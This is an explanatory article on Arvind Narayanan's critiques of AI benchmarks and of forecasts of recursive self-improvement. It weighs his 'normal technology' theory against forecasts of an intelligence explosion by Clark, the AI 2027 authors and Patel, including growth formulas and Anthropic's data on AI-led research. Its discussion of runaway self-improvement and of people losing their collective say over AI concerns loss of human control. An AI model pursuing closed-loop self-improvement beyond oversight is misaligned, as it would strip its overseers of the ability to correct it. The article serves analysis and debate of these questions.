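# Arvind Narayanan's critiques of AI benchmarks, capability forecasts and predictions of recursive self-improvement

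## Who Arvind Narayanan is and what the forecasts claim

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University. He studies how to evaluate AI systems, and he disputes much of what other people infer from the results. He accepts that AI capabilities are rising fast, but not that rising test scores put AI close to automating complex work, or that AI systems will therefore soon take over AI research and improve themselves at a runaway pace. Prominent people inside and outside the leading AI companies hold versions of the two views he rejects, and some give dates.

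### Narayanan, Kapoor and the Princeton group

Narayanan earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and did postdoctoral research at Stanford. He became director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in July 2023 (Rouse, 2023, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*). Little of his earlier work was about forecasting. He co-wrote textbooks on cryptocurrencies and on fairness in machine learning, and led a project to uncover how companies collect and use personal information. According to Princeton University's *Bio*, his work was among the first to show how machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes.

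He became a public critic of AI claims in 2019, when he shared slides titled "AI Snake Oil" on Twitter. In them he argued that much of what companies sell as AI does not and cannot work. The slides went viral, according to VentureBeat. He then started a newsletter of the same name with Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student and a former software engineer at Facebook, and in September 2024 they published a book with the same title. A year later they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the title of an essay they had written that April. In the newsletter, they explained that the new name reflected a shift in focus from current AI products to the medium-term future of AI. A second book is due in 2027.

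Kapoor co-authored most of the arguments people attribute to Narayanan. Kapoor says he completed his doctorate in July 2026 and will join the University of California, Berkeley as an assistant professor in July 2027. He is also a founder of STABL, a research non-profit that works on how society can adapt to advanced AI.

The technical side of the work comes from a Princeton group called SAgE, short for Science of Agent Evaluation. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The group builds tests as well as criticizing them. Princeton University's *SAgE* page lists projects including a public leaderboard that compares agents on both cost and accuracy, and CORE-Bench, a set of 270 tasks in which an agent must reproduce the computed results of 90 scientific papers. The group's funders include Coefficient Giving and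 Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI and Google have given it free use of their models for evaluation. Members of the group also run CRUX, a project with researchers from other universities and the UK AI Security Institute that tests agents on long, messy real-world tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor keep a dated index of their essays that notes who wrote each one. Of the nine texts that matter most here, Narayanan wrote only two alone, both in the second half of 2026.

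- March 2023: AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, on why exam scores are a poor guide to professional work.
- June 2024: "AI scaling myths", by the same two in AI Snake Oil, on why past gains from larger models do not guarantee future ones.
- December 2024: *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Kapoor, on the poor record of industry insiders as forecasters.
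- April 2025: *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, on why AI will transform the economy over decades.
- February 2026: *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues including Narayanan, on whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more able.
- April 2026, with the full paper in May: *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, on judging agents by a few long real-world trials.
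- July 2026: *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan's keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, on why self-improving AI would not put everyone out of work.
- August 2026: *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and 22 others including Narayanan, on two attempts to have an agent do a research project by itself.
- September 2026: a note on Substack in which Narayanan comments on data about AI-led research that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had released in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

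Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal." Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In the ICML keynote, Narayanan said "We're not AI skeptics" and put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### What the terms mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, the model receives the code of a real open-source program and a real bug report. It must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Once the best models score close to 100%, researchers call the benchmark saturated, and it can no longer be used to tell which of those models is stronger.

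Construct validity is the separate question of whether a benchmark measures the ability people take it to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor used the bar exam as an example in 2023. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile, but lawyers' work does not consist of answering bar exam questions, and the exam's emphasis on legal knowledge favors a system trained on an enormous amount of text.

In the first CRUX trial, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. An agent combines a language model, which selects each action, with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop in which it acts and receives the result. OpenAI's Codex is a scaffold, and so is OpenClaw, which works with models from different companies. When an agent fails, the model might have succeeded in a better scaffold. To account for this possibility,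 Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two research trials with a different model in Codex, that model's native scaffold.

In this debate, capability means how often an agent succeeds on average, and reliability means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it behaves. Narayanan and colleagues gave the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. It is capable of delivering food, but too unreliable for anyone to depend on.

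A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check automatically and with little effort. Making a small language model train faster is such a task, since a computer can measure both the training time and the model's quality. Developers can also train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with several recent gains in coding and mathematics. In open-ended research, by contrast, the investigator must choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognize when an approach has failed, and no program can score those choices as they happen.

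Forecasters rely above all on a measure called the time horizon, which the evaluation organization METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement runs as follows. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

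p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR (2026) has also cautioned that people cannot necessarily hand an AI every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98%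 or more.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. If two models both score near the maximum on SWE-bench but one does much better on a harder mathematics test, the index can rank that model higher. This makes it useful for tracking progress over years in which individual tests saturate. Its points have no natural unit, though, so a gain of ten points does not translate into hours of work or a share of anyone's job.

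### From rising scores to an intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors, each better at building AI than the last. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in AI capability that some people expect to follow.

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

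Today's forecasters start from systems that are good at code and certain kinds of research, so they need more steps to reach Good's conclusion than he did, since he started from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything. In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark (2026) use public benchmarks and the company's internal data to describe the early steps, and they say that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Other forecasters make stronger claims. Their combined argument has five steps, and each depends on the question in italics after it.

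1. Scores rise. Models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years, and forecasters read such gains as growth in the ability to do real work. *Do benchmark scores show that AI can do a job, and do more capable agents become more reliable?*
2. The trend continues. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and they reason that, if this holds, tasks that take a person weeks could come within reach in 2027. *Can the trend lines be extrapolated?*
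3. Agents automate AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of a system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved at roughly 60% by the end of 2028. He bases this mainly on benchmark trends, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. *Can AI agents do open-ended research?*
4. Progress accelerates. Automated researchers build better models, which make better researchers, and no bottleneck (a slow but necessary part of the process) holds the loop back. *Does automating tasks speed up the whole of AI development?*
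5. AI becomes able to do most work, and does it. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted AI as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of months, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. *Would self-improving AI lead to superintelligence or mass automation?*

Few forecasters predict every step in the chain. Clark's 60% estimate is for the third step, and someone could accept it while expecting modest gains. Patel's forecast is much broader, but even if AI reached expert level in every field, hospitals, courts and firms would still have to adopt it before it did most of the work there.

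The evidence for the early steps is also weaker than the smooth curves suggest. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that existing benchmarks and other data are not enough to forecast how far the automation of AI research will go. This finding also weakens confident dismissals of the forecasts, and CSET warned that extreme scenarios may be difficult to rule out in advance.

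Narayanan's texts address every step, but he does not give each equal weight. In his September note he conceded that the failures his team had found in research agents might soon disappear, and he did not rely on them in his argument. In the keynote he went further and granted that companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab. He disagrees most firmly about the last two steps, where he expects the slow parts of research and of the wider economy to limit the speed of progress however good the models become.

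## Narayanan's case that AI changes work slowly

Narayanan disagrees with the forecasters because of a theory about how powerful technologies reach the economy. He and Kapoor set it out in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, drawing on the standard social-science account of how innovations spread. They argue that once a better AI model exists, people still have to build products with it, learn to use them and finally reorganize their work around them, and that the reorganization takes decades.

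### Four stages from a better model to a changed economy

In the ICML keynote, which he published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan illustrated the four stages with software engineering.

1. **Methods and capabilities.** Language models get better at writing code.
2. **Products.** Programmers rarely work with a bare model. Coding agents changed their jobs, because these products turn a model's latent ability into something a worker can use.
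3. **Early adoption.** At first many people tried "vibe coding," which means describing a program in plain language and accepting more or less whatever comes back. That proved a poor way to make production software, and engineers have since developed more careful ways of directing agents.
4. **Adaptation.** The industry reorganizes. Here Narayanan can only speculate. If agents could write programs of ten million lines without filling them with bugs and security holes, it would make little sense to sell one program to a billion people. Each team could have its own. Companies might write most of their software in-house, and there might be no need for a separate software industry.

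He said in July 2026 that the fourth stage had not really started, even in software, where people took up agents early.

In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Uplift studies, which test whether a tool helps professionals | The last stretch from demonstration to product; the gap between capability and reliability |
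| Early adoption | Surveys of use | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Safety concerns can slow even a technology that improves by learning from its own results. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this loop took over two decades because developers could not safely expand the driving much from one round to the next.

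They found a similar lag in software that makes predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most of the about 50 applications they reviewed used decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

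Adaptation is slower still because it requires changes that no one person can make, such as rewriting the liability rules for audits. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control to show how long institutions can put off such changes. It still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the disadvantages of not modernizing are plain. Much of the knowledge within firms is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn each industry, and sometimes each organization, separately.

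Mistakes can kill in cars, hospitals and air traffic control, so these examples are weaker evidence about ordinary office work. For office work, Narayanan relies more on history.

### What happened when factories got electricity

Before electricity, one large steam engine powered a whole factory through a system of gears and belts. When electric power became available, factory owners replaced the steam engine but kept the rest of the system, and they gained little.

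Electricity could deliver power wherever a machine needed it. Owners benefited once they stopped arranging machines around a central engine and laid out the factory around the production line. This required new buildings, and firms in many industries also had to experiment to find out what worked. Workers gained autonomy, and managers had to hire and train them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor take this account from the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity gains were still hard to see nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

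According to Devine (1983), steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories at the turn of the century. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used electric motors, those motors provided about 78%. Devine calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete shift in energy use, so 45 years was quick for such a change. However, his figures only measure the use of motors, so they are better evidence for the length of the delay than for David's explanation of it.

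Computers were also slow to raise productivity. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* recounts that the economist Robert Solow joked in the 1980s that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity was then growing at its slowest rate in decades.

Narayanan uses the story to argue against the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for human workers. He thinks a company that replaces an employee with an agent and changes nothing else is repeating the factory owners' mistake. He also doubts that AI companies can do the reorganizing for their customers, since electric utilities were never responsible for working out how a factory should run.

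### What a capability forecast leaves out

If the theory is right, most of the evidence in the debate describes only the first stage. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both measure what models can do. Even if Favaro and Clark are right that AI could handle tasks lasting weeks in 2027, it would still be unclear when firms will redesign their work to hand such tasks over.

ChatGPT provides a small example. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day, according to the guide. Use then rose sharply with GPT-5, because ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. The ability already existed, but people needed a better product to benefit from it. The example also shows, however, that some barriers after the first stage can disappear very quickly.

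Forecasting a technology and forecasting its effects also seem to be different skills. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his technical predictions eerily accurate. His predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded to one of them on a podcast. This is the record of only one forecaster, though an unusually good one.

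Because the theory places the obstacles outside the models, it also implies that the economy would keep changing for a couple of decades even if models stopped improving today. In the keynote, Narayanan therefore agreed in one sense with people who say artificial general intelligence is already here. He argued that existing AI could transform the economy and that what remains is the slow work of using it. He doesn't expect any capability milestone to bring those gains all at once. For the same reason, he and Kapoor think a country gains little by reaching a given capability a few months before its rivals.

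### The condition on which the theory holds

Narayanan grants that technical progress is rapid, but he doesn't accept the effects that forecasters expect from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize two groups and place themselves between them. One group expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, while the other treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants to make AI fit them.

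Narayanan's largest concession, made in the keynote, is that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future impacts very different from its past ones. He named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, a subject he now emphasizes more than he used to. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor explained that they had barely discussed self-improvement because it was not a crux for them, since an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. By November 2026, measuring progress toward self-improvement came first on the research agenda of STABL, which Narayanan and Bommasani were founding with Kapoor. They want early warning if their model of progress is wrong.

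Ordinary progress does not count as that warning. A new model that doubled every benchmark score would still belong to the first stage, and the guide tells readers not to become more skeptical of the theory because of a breakthrough. The theory is therefore consistent, but hard to test by watching models improve.

Self-improvement would be a harder test because the comparison with past technologies might no longer apply. The journalist Derek Thompson admires the 2025 essay and thinks it fits much of the economic evidence. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) points out that earlier technologies could not improve themselves. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." An AI system that can build its successor might also be able to design the products and plan the reorganization, so that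 all four stages speed up together.

Narayanan expects that little would change quickly even if a company achieved self-improvement. If that happens and the rest of the economy carries on at its usual pace, his view will have held in the case where he had most reason to expect it to fail. Separately, he argued in a September 2026 note that fully closed-loop self-improvement is where people could lose their collective say over AI, and that it would be a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power.

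### Common misreadings

The essay's title has caused much of the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been more accurate, but would not have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. They don't use "normal" to mean dull or predictable. They point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis," in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived by September 2025.

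Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep rising fast, so a weak release is no evidence for their view. Some readers came to the essay because GPT-5 had disappointed them and took it as a prediction that AI would stop progressing, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange.

Others treat the essay as one extreme and *AI 2027* as the other, and look for the truth in between. The guide warns against this, because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society and a mixture may contradict itself. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. They also place their expectations for AI's effect on labor at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study it.

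Slow adoption does not make AI safe, and reading the argument that way is a more dangerous mistake. Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The May 2026 reply to him in AI as Normal Technology agrees that the two questions are separate, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adapt before doing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse instead depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and how well society can prepare.

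Critics have also asked them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, but they decline because they think too much depends on political and institutional choices. They did predict that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. In May 2026 Thompson found that economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was below 5%, which fits that prediction so far.

### The objection that AI spreads faster than motors did

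AI reaches people through devices they already own, whereas a factory owner who wanted electric power had to buy motors and rewire a building. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

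Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion should be measured by how long people use AI and for what, not by its deployment. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Comparisons with the personal computer also leave out that computers were much more expensive than chatbots. They grant that instant access has removed one barrier and probably made diffusion slightly faster. They suggest that it feels much faster because people must now decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it, whereas they had years to get used to the internet because computers were expensive and dial-up was slow.

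One of their arguments has aged poorly. In the guide, they played down ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in its first two months by noting that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, but that slowdown did not last.

Newer figures support the distinction between access and deep use. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* summarizes US Census Bureau research, which found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Two thirds of the adopters used it mainly to assist with tasks, and only 2% reported job cuts because of it. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November 2026 that AI use was "wide but shallow." Like Narayanan, they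 said that firms set the pace, but they warned that white-collar workers might face something like the "China shock," the concentrated loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports.

But shallow use now does not rule out rapid change later. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too easily from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. The effects might well be gradual at first whether or not that conclusion is true.

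The harder part of the objection is that AI may do some of the adapting itself. Unlike a factory motor, an agent can learn how a workplace runs by reading the firm's documents, and it can use the same software as the staff, so it might fit in without anyone redesigning the workplace. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. If a model lacks a skill, a company could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings.

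Narayanan expects people to keep the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between well-defined tasks. The recording proposal weakens this part of his case because it is a way to capture knowledge that no one has written down. It does much less to overcome regulatory barriers. A model might learn to do a doctor's job from recordings, but it would still need permission to treat patients, and someone would still have to decide who pays when it makes a mistake.

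Much therefore depends on why electrification took 40 years. David attributes the delay partly to a long search for better ways to run a factory and partly to the slow work of changing buildings and working practices. Capable AI could shorten the search a great deal, but it is less clear whether it could get people to agree to the changes any faster.

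## The forecasters' case for rapid self-improvement

People who expect rapid self-improvement start from the difference Thompson points out, which is that AI models already do part of the work of building their successors. In their view, progress will speed up once AI takes over the work of a few thousand researchers and engineers, whose employers want to automate it, even if AI has not yet transformed hospitals or law firms.

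In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why companies may automate AI research before most other work. The research happens almost entirely on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and the companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its rivals. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

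### How the feedback loop works

Chan and colleagues concentrate on a loop that runs through software alone, without new chips:

1. AI agents take over research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. The research workforce grows. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. Such a company now employs thousands.
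3. This workforce finds better training methods, better data and more efficient ways to use the chips.
4. The company runs the improved models on the same chips, which gives it a larger or more capable workforce, and the loop starts again.

The last step can happen almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. To show why the size of the workforce should matter, Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth as many researchers.

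The loop can slow because ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The loop accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The condition for acceleration

A formula from the economics of growth makes this precise. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) presents it,

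dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labor. The exponent λ sets how much extra labor helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labor, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E and dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. Forecasters usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is what they call the returns to research effort.

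For a small example, let λ be 1 and suppose that the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

| β | r | First doubling | Fourth doubling | Seventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4/3 | 0.75 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

When r is 1.5, the company needs about 60% more research labor after each doubling to keep the same growth rate, but it gets 100% more. When r is 0.75, it needs about 150% more, so progress slows even though the workforce is still growing. Taken literally, the formula makes quality infinite in under five years when r is 1.5. No real process could do that, so the claim is only that progress accelerates as long as r stays above 1.

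Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

The conclusion depends heavily on those two conditions. The estimates come from a period when people did the research, and they account only for diminishing returns. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation and training runs that take months could each hold the loop back, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these mixed and partly indirect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that runaway growth in software is plausible but that the evidence is not conclusive. It also cites a survey in which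 the median AI researcher put the chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI at 20%.

### AI 2027 and its authors' later forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents the loop as a dated scenario, drawing on trend lines, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI lets a fictional company, OpenBrain, make a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress in a week, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). OpenBrain's AI then takes over all coding and advances to superintelligence during 2027.

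*AI 2027* places the intelligence explosion in 2027 because its authors considered that the single most likely year, not because they thought the explosion more likely than not by then. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median, the date with even odds on either side, had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected less help from partly automated research. By April 2026 agents had improved faster than expected, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

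The largest change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if the people it could keep were the best in the world. All six authors think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.
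- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work. The authors put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them in August, giving the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027," and said it might instead come in 2028 or 2029.

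METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before did the most to change their minds. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They place this speed-up about five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, the chance of it happening by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

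They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
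| Run the team's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR misjudged how much of the acceleration came from AI, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not settle on an explanation for why their earlier model had been so far off.

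Others who take the loop seriously disagree about the odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he worries that some people are overreacting. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind told Dwarkesh Patel that the evidence does not justify high confidence in a software-only explosion, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

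The step from the first milestone to the second needs a separate argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that Lifland and colleagues treat this step as just another research problem that an automated researcher would solve. Many people with later forecasts think the step depends on collecting data in fields outside AI research. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings cannot show which view is right.

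### What Anthropic found in its own work

In June 2026 Favaro and Clark tried to show the early stages of self-improvement with evidence from inside Anthropic. They reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was lower, because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

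Their tests of research ability follow an order from fixed goals to open judgment, and the results become weaker along the way.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs will become 52 times faster.

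In a second experiment, Claude agents designed their own studies of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

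The third test concerned research judgment. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% shows that the models were improving, but the 20% figure is a better guide to how much they still had to improve.

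Favaro and Clark admit that choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and that current training methods may never teach AI to do it. But they argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. So even if AI never develops good judgment, people who spend all their time choosing directions could each guide far more work than before. They also suspect that models will learn research judgment, just as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a while.

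Of the three futures they describe, they think the first, a stalled trend, is unlikely. They believe the evidence points to the second, in which AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction. The third is full self-improvement, which they call plausible without giving a date. Their view is more cautious than that of Lifland and colleagues.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

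Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and may be only months away.

Patel's main evidence is how fast AI went from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving famous open problems in 2026. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that these successes are mostly in proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. But AI solved the problems anyway, and Patel thinks these other abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. An AI company mainly wants to know which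 recipe makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can use a recipe that nobody understands.

He also thinks AI research contains many discoveries that people could have made earlier. He cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who believes someone could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017, because other researchers had already worked out the benefits of attention, its central mechanism. An AI system that reads everything and tries combinations without tiring might find such discoveries quickly. But the right combination is easier to see in hindsight, and a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick it out from all the combinations that would have failed.

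The comparison with mathematics is also weak because an idea that improves a small AI model may fail in a large one, whereas a correct proof is correct at any size. Chan and colleagues consider this question unsettled. They say researchers may learn little about the largest models from cheap experiments, although they can already make some predictions from very small models.

Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* and agreed with several of their premises. He said that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job, and that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. He called it naive to think that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI that is unusually good at AI research, not on today's models being good employees.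 He thinks such AI could make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, with the general abilities coming at the end of that year.

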